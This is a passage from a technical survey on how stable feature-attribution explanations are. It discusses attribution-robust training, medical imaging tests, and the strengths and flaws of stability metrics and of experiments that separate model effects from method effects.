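The vector $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')$ is the Integrated Gradients attribution of the loss, with $x$ as the baseline. It therefore divides the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels. The penalty adds up the sizes of these shares for the worst nearby image.

Without the absolute values, completeness would reduce the sum to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the expression then becomes the largest loss on any nearby image, which is the quantity standard adversarial training minimises to make predictions robust. Adversarial training therefore already limits attributions to some extent, but it allows large changes in opposite directions to cancel out.

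Chen and colleagues then attacked Integrated Gradients on three kinds of network, using the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of the most important pixels that stayed the same, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. The last column gives results for networks trained with both their penalty and adversarial training.

| Data | Standard training | Adversarial training | Attribution training |
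|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 47 (99.2) | 63 (98.4) | 72 (98.3) |
| Clothing | 39 (90.9) | 46 (85.7) | 72 (85.4) |
| Traffic signs | 54 (98.6) | 69 (97.6) | 74 (95.7) |
| Flowers | 8 (86.8) | 56 (83.8) | 66 (82.4) |

The explanation method was the same in all three columns and only the training differed, so much of the original instability must come from the standard networks. On the flower photographs, adversarial training alone accounts for most of the gain. The error rate on the clothing images rises from 9.1 to 14.6 percent, although Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. The optimisation also left much of the attribution penalty in place. On the digits, the ordinary loss typically ended near 1 while the penalty was still between 10 and 20, and deeper networks made the training unstable.

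Chen and colleagues call attributions facts about a model and write that a model with brittle attributions "can never be trusted". They add that robust attributions need not be correct. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly objects that training for stable explanations does not guarantee that the model uses the right features. Some evidence from medicine is encouraging. In a study of fracture detection co-written by Bagheri Shouraki (2025), the explanations of robust models better matched regions that an orthopaedic surgeon had marked. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), a robust model's map for a CT slice of a kidney stayed on the relevant anatomy under attack, while a standard model's map changed markedly and looked almost like noise. This is only one image, and robust training produces a different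 model from the one whose explanations were unstable.

### Attacks and ordinary noise in medical images

In the most detailed recent test, *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) attacked ten explanation methods on eight networks that classify skin lesions, retinal scans or chest X-rays. Each attack used 100 images, changed no pixel by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels and preserved the prediction. They also applied three kinds of ordinary damage to all the test images: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise.

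The following figures are for a ResNet-50 on the skin images. They give the structural similarity between the maps before and after each change:

| Method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The plain gradient fell to 0.29 under attack and to 0.36 at lower contrast, although the lower contrast reduced the network's accuracy only from 91 to 90 percent. The results for JPEG compression and speckle are harder to interpret because accuracy dropped to 77 and 73 percent, so many of the maps explain a different prediction.

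Repetto and colleagues rate SmoothGrad as the most robust method for convolutional networks. But its similarity is nearly the same in all four columns, and on another network, ConvNeXt, it stays between 0.81 and 0.82. It is suspicious that a deliberate attack does no more damage than a slight loss of contrast. SmoothGrad's random sampling may account for most of the difference between explanations, in which case two runs on the unaltered image would also score about 0.62. Fixing the seed or comparing two such runs would show whether sampling is the cause.

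How well an explanation withstands attack also depends on the network. On chest X-rays, AttnLRP, a method for transformers, kept a similarity of 0.92 under attack with one vision transformer and 0.53 with another. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, found a similar dependence on the network without using attacks. They ranked 11 methods on six measures, including the largest change in the map under small perturbations. SmoothGrad had the best average rank on eye images with a ResNet-50, but came last overall on the medical data with a vision transformer.

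Grad-CAM++ shows why results from attacks don't carry over to ordinary images. It does worse than SmoothGrad under attack and far better when the contrast drops, so a hospital worried about scanner settings would choose wrongly if it went by the attack. (The choice of measure matters too. On a simple pixel distance, SmoothGrad comes out far ahead of Grad-CAM++ under JPEG compression and speckle, and the two are about level when the contrast drops.)

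In high dimensions, an attack can have a much larger effect than random changes of the same size. Take a single unit whose weights $w$ have length 1 and look like random draws from a bell curve. If each of a photograph's 150,528 values moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, $w \cdot x$ typically changes by about $\varepsilon$. An attacker who picks the signs can change it by about $310\,\varepsilon$. A successful attack is therefore almost no evidence of how often such a change would arise by accident.

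Ordinary noise can still change explanations. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the maps barely changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, reports that moderate random noise disturbed the maps of every network except a ResNet-18, while blur did less damage. These tests sample changes that a microscope or scanner might cause, without an adversary. By contrast, a bank that writes its own model can search for the worst case and then use it for every applicant.

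## Metrics of explanation stability

Comparing the stability of explanation methods requires a metric, since an attack may expose only one fragile explanation. Most stability metrics measure how much an attribution changes when something else is changed. They differ in what they change and in what they compare the attribution's change with. These two choices determine which causes of instability are mixed together in a high score.

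### Movement per change in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the bull mastiff pair by searching for the largest value of a ratio, the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|A(x)-A(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The local Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which the attribution $A$ changes near $x$. Tiny changes make little sense for categorical data, such as criminal records, so one study estimated the constant for such data by comparing only real test cases within $\epsilon$ of each other. The researchers say that no value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods.

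Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|A(x')-A(x)\| .$$

Maximum sensitivity is never more than $r$ times the Lipschitz estimate for the same neighbourhood, and it stays finite whenever the scores are bounded, while the Lipschitz estimate may not. In the lender's $\min(u,v)$ model, the gradient changes by 1.41 at the kink. An applicant with sub-scores of 0.499 and 0.500 is about 0.0007 from the kink, so the Lipschitz estimate is about 2,000. For an applicant with sub-scores of 0.4999 and 0.500, it is about 20,000, although the gradient changes by the same amount. The maximum sensitivity is 1.41 for both applicants.

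With the exact gradient as the target, all of this movement is due to model sensitivity, but neither formula has a term for the model's behaviour. If researchers treat the result as a property of the method, they attribute the effect of a kink in the model to the method.

Estimation noise also affects both metrics. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.1, noise alone gives a ratio of about 100 for inputs 0.001 apart, and the ratio grows without limit as the inputs get closer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods that query the model, such as LIME, are less stable than gradient methods, but sampling noise may account for part of that gap. Their models for the tabular data were mostly random forests, whose output jumps at every split, so even exact SHAP scores would jump there.

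How the maximum is computed also matters. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) follows Yeh and colleagues in taking the largest change over 50 random perturbations with $r = 0.1$. It first scales every map to length 1, since otherwise a method could look ten times more stable by returning scores a tenth of the size. For a photograph, 50 random draws will almost certainly miss the worst direction, so the "maximum" is closer to a typical change than to what an attacker could achieve. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) also reports the average change, but keeps the maximum because the average can be acceptable even when one deviation is large.

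Since a constant explanation has a perfect sensitivity of zero, Yeh and colleagues pair the metric with a measure of faithfulness. Infidelity is the mean squared error when the attribution predicts how the output changes under a random perturbation $I$:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot A(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Yeh and colleagues write that SmoothGrad improved both measures for every method and dataset, but their table lists the plain gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR10 as 1.15 both with and without smoothing.

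Infidelity depends on the size of the perturbation $I$. At $x = 0$ on the rippled line, the exact gradient is 2 and the smoothed gradient, with $\sigma = 0.03$, is 1.011. For $I = 1$, the exact gradient has an infidelity of about 1, while the smoothed gradient has an infidelity of 0.0003. For $I = 0.001$, the exact gradient is more faithful. Sarpong and Commey therefore see the real conflict as between faithfulness at the point and faithfulness averaged over a neighbourhood, not between stability and faithfulness.

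### Movement relative to the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate assumes the model behaves alike on similar inputs. Where it does not, they argue, the explanation should change. They propose three ratios with the same numerator, the percentage change in the attribution. The output-relative version is

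$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{A(x)-A(x')}{A(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $h$ is the logit, the fraction in the numerator divides feature by feature, and $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The small number $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The input-relative version (RIS) divides by the percentage change in the input instead, and the representation-relative version (RRS) by the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer. High values mean instability in all three.

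Two loan models with income as their only feature show the effect of changing the denominator. In the first, an applicant earning 50,000 has a logit of 1, and one earning 50,500 has a logit of 3 because the lender adds a bonus above 50,200. The correct scores for income, measured from a baseline with a logit of 0, are 1 and 3. The second model has no bonus and its logit rises only from 1 to 1.01, but a noisy method still returns scores of 1 and 3. The third row of the table uses the two-feature ripple model at the two points from the attack by hand, with $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.001$.

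| Case | Scores | Output | Input-relative | Output-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus rule, exact scores | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 200 | 1 |
| No bonus, noisy scores | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1.01 | 200 | 200 |
| Ripple, exact gradient | (1.5, −0.5) → (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 → 1 | 190 | 4,200 |

The input-relative score is about equally bad in all three cases. The output-relative score correctly distinguishes the first case, where the model accounts for the change under the bonus rule, from the second, where the noisy method is at fault. It is misleading in the third case, where the exact gradient scores 21 times worse than the noisy method because the model's gradient changed direction while its output stayed the same. The score of 4,200 is also arbitrary, since an $\epsilon_{\min}$ of 0.0001 would make it 42,000.

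Hidden activations might reveal such a turn, but a hidden unit near zero can easily change by 1,000 percent even if it has no influence on the output. That change lowers the ratio and can make a bad method look stable.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the three ratios on German credit records, COMPAS bail decisions and the Adult income data. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They took 100 test cases, made 50 slightly perturbed copies of each, and computed attributions with the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigned random scores. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation-relative and output-relative scores, outperforming the others by 12.7 percent on average.

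For every method, the median input-relative score was lower than the other two medians. Agarwal and colleagues infer that differences between inputs dominate this score and that the other two better capture the model's behaviour. But the three scores are ratios whose denominators have different units, so their levels are not comparable. Each score also uses the same denominator for all seven methods on any one pair of inputs, so the choice of denominator can't change which method looks most stable on that pair. It affects the ranking only by changing which pairs produce the maximum. The relative metrics are more useful for judging whether a particular change in an explanation matches a change in the model's behaviour than for ranking methods.

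*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) is more cautious about its own metric, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability. It describes the index as a joint property of the model and the explainer, since a locally smooth model produces stable explanations by construction. For gradient-boosted models, 80 to 89 percent of the variance in the index was independent of prediction stability. The paper takes this as confirmation that the index captures something specific to explanations. It does, but this independent variance can still include real changes in the model's local behaviour that leave the predictions unchanged, as in the ripple model.

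### Small shifts in an image

The choice of numerator also matters. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) compares attributions in three common ways. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two attributions have in common. Kendall's rank correlation depends on how many pairs of features keep their order, and cosine similarity depends on the angle between the two attribution vectors. None of them detects a change that multiplies every score by the same positive factor.

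For images, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that top-$k$ intersection treats a shift of one pixel like a jump across the picture. If $S$ and $T$ are the sets of top pixels before and after a change, the usual measure is $|S \cap T|/k$. They replace it with

$$\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k},$$

where $N_w$ adds all pixels up to $w$ steps away in each direction. Under the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, the top 100 pixels of Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits had a strict overlap of around 40 percent. With a tolerance of one pixel, the first of the two new measures was above 90 percent. Much of what looked like a successful attack had moved importance only to neighbouring pixels.

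The tolerant measure is also easier to satisfy by chance. If the top 100 pixels were scattered at random over a 784-pixel digit image, two unrelated maps would have a strict overlap of 13 percent but a tolerant overlap of about 70 percent. The rise from 40 to 90 percent is therefore less impressive than it seems. Kamath and colleagues also choose the top pixels so that no two lie in the same small window. For one flower photograph, this and a tolerance of two pixels raised the overlap from 0.14 to 0.95. Spread-out pixels with wide margins cover much more of the image, so chance agreement rises again.

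Kamath and colleagues also showed people a flower photograph with its original map and the map after noise or an attack. They count 70 percent of the answers as agreeing with the tolerant measure and 30 percent as agreeing with the strict one. However, the 70 percent includes people who noticed a difference but found both maps relevant to the image, and people who preferred the altered map. The survey therefore shows that most people did not prefer the original map, which is a weaker result than most people finding the two maps alike.

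Kamath and colleagues conclude that attributions appear fragile because the metrics are fragile. This is too sweeping, because Dombrowski and colleagues altered an image of a dog so that its explanation matched that of a cat, and tolerating shifts of a few pixels does not account for such a change. The tolerance also has no equivalent in a loan application, where the field next to income may be a telephone number. And it changes only how far an attribution must move to count as unstable, so the score still mixes model sensitivity with the faults of the attribution method.

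### Stability and the ability to tell classes apart

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, use a single input and compare the explanations of all the model's outputs. They build a matrix $R$ whose column $j$ is the attribution for class $j$, scaled to add up to 1. Multiplying $R$ by a vector $y$ of output values then gives the explanation of any combination of classes. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $R$ limit how much this step magnifies $y$:

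$$\|Ry\| \le \sigma_1\|y\| .$$

They define stability as $1/\sigma_1$. Their second quantity, target sensitivity, is $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$ and reflects how well the maps distinguish between classes. (It has nothing to do with model sensitivity.) The combined score is the product of the two. With two features and two classes, it works as follows:

| Maps for the two classes | Stability | Target sensitivity | Combined score |
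|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (3, −2) and (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The uninformative maps in the first row are as stable as the clean ones in the second, but they get the lowest possible combined score. In the third row, large positive and negative scores nearly cancel, as they do in noisy gradient maps, and stability falls to a fifth.

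Maess and colleagues tested this on 100 images each from ImageNet and a set of handwritten digits. One of the methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Its parameter $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. On ImageNet, $\gamma = 0.005$ gave speckled maps that differed between classes, and $\gamma = 0.3$ gave clean maps that hardly differed. The combined score was highest at 0.04. But a faithfulness test, which removes the top-ranked pixels and records how far the output falls, gave its best result at 0.3. For SmoothGrad, the combined score was highest at a noise level of 0.32, while the removal test gave its best result at 0.1. Maess and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from any one metric.

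On the digits, SmoothGrad's best combined score was 1.00, the minimum. This may be because the ten maps were nearly proportional to one another, or because one class's gradients added up to almost zero, so that scaling them to add up to 1 would produce a column far larger than the others.

This kind of stability concerns changes in $y$ while the input stays fixed, so it cannot detect the instability of the $\min$ model. With a single output, $R$ is the column $(1,0)$ for one applicant and $(0,1)$ for the other. Both columns have $\sigma_1 = 1$, so the metric is the same for both applicants even though the gradient flips between them.

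### Whether the prediction survives

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" for a property of the prediction. They keep the highest-scoring features, mask the rest and record the model's prediction. Then they restore up to $r$ of the masked features at random. The stability rate is

$$\tau_r = \Pr\big[\text{the prediction stays the same after adding up to } r \text{ features}\big].$$

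In one example, the image patches chosen by LIME are enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef". Hard stability, an older condition, requires the prediction to stay the same under every possible addition, whereas soft stability measures how often it stays the same.

This rate is easy to estimate for any model. By a standard inequality, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ random additions are enough to estimate it to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is 150 queries. If none of 22 random additions changes the prediction, then with the same 90% confidence, at most a tenth of all additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but it allows exceptions, which hard stability does not.

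One study tested five methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, dividing each into 196 patches and keeping the top quarter of the patches. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by two gradient-based methods, and random selections had the lowest. On a language model that classified tweets, the methods' stability rates were hard to tell apart.

Scores can be unstable even when $\tau_r$ is high. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a high income or high savings, and an applicant has both. Selecting only income gives a stability rate of 1, and so does selecting only savings. A method that picks one of them at random therefore gets a perfect rate in every run, though its scores can change completely between runs. The rate also depends on how the model treats unrealistic, masked inputs. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* avoids masking by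 holding the selected features fixed and finding the smallest change to the others that alters the prediction. A larger required change means a better selection. Like $\tau_r$, this tests whether the selected features are sufficient, not whether a similar input would get the same ones.

### Whether a ranking survives a second run

The metric of Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, isolates estimation noise by varying only the random seed. Conti and colleagues run the method 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure how far the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features are separated:

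$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)} .$$

The value is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features for which every pair has a separation of at least some threshold, set at 0.9. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, meeting this threshold requires the averages of two features to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. With independent errors, a single run would then put them in the wrong order about 3 percent of the time.

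They compared SHAP and LIME on four tabular datasets, using 50 cases per dataset and the same number of samples for both methods. For a random forest on the customer churn and diabetes data, SHAP's scores hardly varied between runs, and its $k$ exceeded LIME's in every case. On the mobile phone price data, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 96 percent of cases. On the heart disease data, SHAP did at least as well in 74 percent of cases and LIME in 36 percent, with ties counted for both.

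The metric measures only estimation noise, so a method that always returned the same arbitrary but distinct numbers would get a perfect score, as Conti and colleagues point out. An accurate method can score badly when two features matter almost equally, a case that also causes problems for S-LIME.

It can help to test only whether the top features, as a group, are separable from the rest. On the churn data, LIME's top four features were separable in about 30 percent of cases, and its top six in about 60 percent. When the top six are separable, a report could name them as important without ranking them.

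## Experiments that separate the model from the method

A stability score describes a whole pipeline in which several things may have changed at once. Controlled experiments change one of them and hold the rest fixed. There are four candidates:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Possible causes of a different attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Model, input, method | Estimation noise |
| Input | Model, method, seed | A real local change in the model, or an error of the method |
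| Model | Input, method, seed | Different behaviour of the two models, or an error of the method |
| Method | Model, input | Different target quantities, or an error of either method |

Changing the seed is the only design that points to a single cause. The other designs need a second check to rule out errors of the method. Fixing the seed is not enough, because the same random draws can produce different errors for two inputs or two models.

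### Explainer seeds and model seeds

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary with the explainer's seed and how much with the model's. In one set of runs, they held a trained model fixed and explained each prediction with five explainer seeds. In the other, they held the explainer seed fixed and retrained the model. For each person, they compared the explanations from all ten pairs of the five runs.

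They tested decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a larger neural network for tables. In the main experiments, SHAP filled in missing features from 100 background cases. The table shows how often two runs disagreed for FT-Transformer when only the explainer seed changed and the background cases were a random draw:

| Dataset | People | Features | Top three features differ | Top feature differs |
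|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, which covers serious late payments, two runs of the attribution method on the same model and person often differ even in which feature they rank as most important.

The same explanations look almost perfectly stable when the measure is the distance between the two vectors of scores. To judge these distances, Hwang and colleagues use a random baseline. It splits a fixed total $T = 0.4$ among $d$ features at random. The average shares $m_1, \dots, m_d$ favour roughly the top third of the features. The typical distance between two such splits is

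$$T\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(1 - m_1^2 - \dots - m_d^2\big)}{\kappa + 1}}\,,$$

where a larger $\kappa$ makes the splits more alike. With 100 background cases, the share of pairs above the baseline rounds to zero on every dataset.

This is partly because the baseline is high. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the baseline's lowest value is 0.125, while scores from 100 random background cases differ on average by only 0.006 to 0.010 from those computed with the full training data. The baseline uses the same total for every dataset, although attributions are probably much smaller where only 6.7 percent of people are late payers. The broader point still holds, because two features with scores of 0.050 and 0.049 can swap ranks after a change of 0.001.

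The baseline for rankings has the opposite problem. It draws two random rankings around a common order, where each pair of features in reversed order multiplies a ranking's probability by $q$. Hwang and colleagues report how often the top three differ by more than this baseline's average distance, which is about 0.3 at $q = 0.3$. But replacing a single feature gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in which features are in the top three exceeds the baseline. A direct calculation shows that two random rankings with $q = 0.3$ have different top threes about 57 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 49 percent for SHAP. SHAP's percentages usefully show how often the reasons change, but they don't show that SHAP is less stable than the random baseline.

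Alice, the rejected applicant from the first section, is an extreme case. The model gave her a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk, and no two of the five runs had the same top three features. The score for her existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank ranged from second to eleventh. For the median person in the German Credit data, the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

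Explanations of confident predictions can still be unstable. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with those of uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations usually varied more for the uncertain group. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, feature rankings for several types of model varied more for the confident group, possibly because many confident predictions there have several small attribution scores close together, so a little noise reorders them.

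Retraining the model generally changed explanations more than changing the explainer's seed did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. This is plausible because a small dataset leaves more room for different models. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and the variation due to the explainer depends on the number of background cases, which was 100 in these comparisons. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 cases reduced the disagreement about the top three from 49 to 19 percent. Which source of variation is larger may therefore depend on the computing budget as well as the data.

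Increasing the background also helps locate the noise. On the Diabetes data, SHAP evaluated every possible set of the eight features, so only the background was left to sample. When all 313 training cases served as background, the disagreement rounded to zero. On German Credit, 9 to 13 percent remained for the neural networks even with the full background. SHAP used only 1,024 of the 65,536 feature sets there, so the remaining noise must come from sampling those sets.

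### Retraining the model

An experiment must vary the sources of instability together to show how they combine. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) crossed seven data samples with seven model seeds and computed feature importance for all 49 combinations with TreeSHAP, which does not need to sample feature sets. The data were artificial, with features in groups of five that correlated at 0.9. The model seed accounted for 40.6 percent of the variance in importance, the data sample for 37.6 percent, and interaction and noise for the remaining 21.8 percent.

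Caraker and colleagues attribute much of the model's share of the instability to gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. When two features are nearly interchangeable, a tiny numerical difference determines which one the first tree uses. They argue that this gives the chosen feature a slight advantage in later trees, and that the advantage accumulates. As evidence, they report that a single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings. But that model also predicted worse than the others, so overfitting may have contributed.

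Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models reduced the variation due to the model seed by 86 percent. On a breast cancer dataset with many overlapping measurements, the average rank correlation between runs rose from 0.38 with a single selected model to 0.93 with averaging. The averaged values describe the training procedure rather than any single model.

Training settings can also change which features a model relies on. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the patients. The attributions of a logistic regression follow directly from its coefficients, so they contain no estimation noise. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene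 HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and for the weakly penalised models in none. A researcher who chooses a penalty for convenience may therefore not realise that it determines which genes they report.

*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a neural network trained on 13 coral samples. When only the training seed changed, the features selected by gradient saliency overlapped no more than expected by chance. An earlier version of the paper had drawn biological conclusions from the saliency scores, and the later version withdrew them.

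Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, asked which properties of a model make its explanations survive retraining on slightly different data. Their analysis has two steps. The first bounds the change in the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\, d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C .$$

Here $L$ is the first model's Lipschitz constant, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, and $C$ is a small constant. The distance $d(D_1, D_2)$ is the sum of the gaps between the two datasets' points when they are paired as closely as possible. Quadrupling $\gamma$ halves the bound, apart from $C$. The second step shows that the average change in the gradient is at most the change in parameters times a factor. For a network with one hidden layer, that factor grows with the size of the weights and the maximum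 curvature of the activation function.

The proofs assume that training always finds a unique minimum and that the loss is quadratic around it, which is unrealistic for deep networks. Meyer and colleagues use the bounds only to predict the direction of each effect. They tested the predictions with networks of five layers, including one that predicts whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. They trained it on data from before 2012 and retrained it after adding the later years:

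| Activation | Weight decay | Average change in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.295 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.001 | 0.076 |

Both predictions hold. However, strong weight decay can shrink all of a model's gradients, which by itself shrinks the difference between two gradients. The share of top five features that both models have in common with the same sign does not depend on scale, and it also improved in the tests. Scale is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

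Both models in each pair started from the same random weights, so the experiment leaves out the variation from different starting points that the coral study found. The explanation method was the same in every row of the table, so within those limits the experiment shows that the model contributes to the instability.

The attribution method also contributes to the instability. When networks that assess loan applications were retrained, plain gradients kept an average of 55 percent of their top five features with the same sign. The average was 66 percent for LIME, 70 percent for KernelSHAP and 94 percent for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad may score higher because the quantity it estimates changes less. With a very wide smoothing window, it would describe the model's overall trend, which is stable but gives little information about an individual applicant.

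### Does stability belong to the model–method pair?

Elangovan and Ting varied both the network and the method in the chest X-ray experiment described in the first section. They conclude from the reversed ranking of InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 that stability is a property of the model–method pair. Besides the overlap of the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, they measured the correlation between them, pixel by pixel:

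| Network | LayerCAM: overlap | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: overlap | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

The reversal in overlap depends heavily on how the diagnoses are weighted. These averages give rarer diagnoses more weight, so tuberculosis gets more than half of the total weight, although it makes up only 4 percent of the test images. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, a difference that Elangovan and Ting class as negligible. Of the five diagnoses, only pneumonia shows the reversal when analyzed separately. DenseNet201 has the higher overlap under both methods for normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 has the higher overlap under both for tuberculosis and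 lung opacity.

A weaker form of their claim, that the method's effect depends on the network, has better support. Switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ lowers InceptionV3's overlap much more than DenseNet201's under either weighting.

Under both methods, ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation. Overlap depends only on which pixels pass a threshold, so heatmaps that highlight most of the image overlap considerably whatever their pattern. For example, two unrelated maps that each cover 70 percent of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.54. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the measure at least as much as on the method.

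The design also limits what we can infer about the causes of instability. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the changes in the heatmaps may accurately reflect changes in the network. InceptionV3 had the most room to improve, and its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.77 to 0.97, while DenseNet201's stayed at about 0.94. If InceptionV3's internal processing changed as much as its score, the high overlap under LayerCAM might mean that the method failed to detect the change.

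The experiment did not test nearby inputs, where the two methods might rank the networks differently again. Two methods are also too few to show how general the pattern is, especially since LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are closely related and were applied to the same layers. The evidence supports reporting the method, the measure and the kind of change along with any stability score.

### Disagreement between methods

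Changing only the method is common outside research. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For the sampling methods, they used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or far more than usually recommended, so estimation noise should explain little of the disagreement.

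On the tabular datasets, the gradient methods fell into two groups. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient for each feature by that feature's value. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly on every type of model the researchers applied them to.

A linear model shows why. If $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return $w_i$ for feature $i$, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both return $w_i x_i$. Suppose income has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5, and savings have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1. The first two methods give scores of $(0.2, 0.5)$ and rank savings first. The other two give $(1.0, 0.5)$ and rank income first. All four methods are exact and stable, but they measure different quantities. The gradient is the effect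 of one more unit of a feature, and the product is how much the feature's present value contributes compared with zero.

Some disagreement has causes other than the choice of target. Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks compared with logistic regression. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control disagreement during training, so it must depend on the model too. The unit of explanation also matters. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole image regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

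People have no reliable way to settle such conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Participants often favoured particular methods, above all KernelSHAP, although agreement with a popular method is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. When explanations conflicted, 86 percent of participants relied on rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

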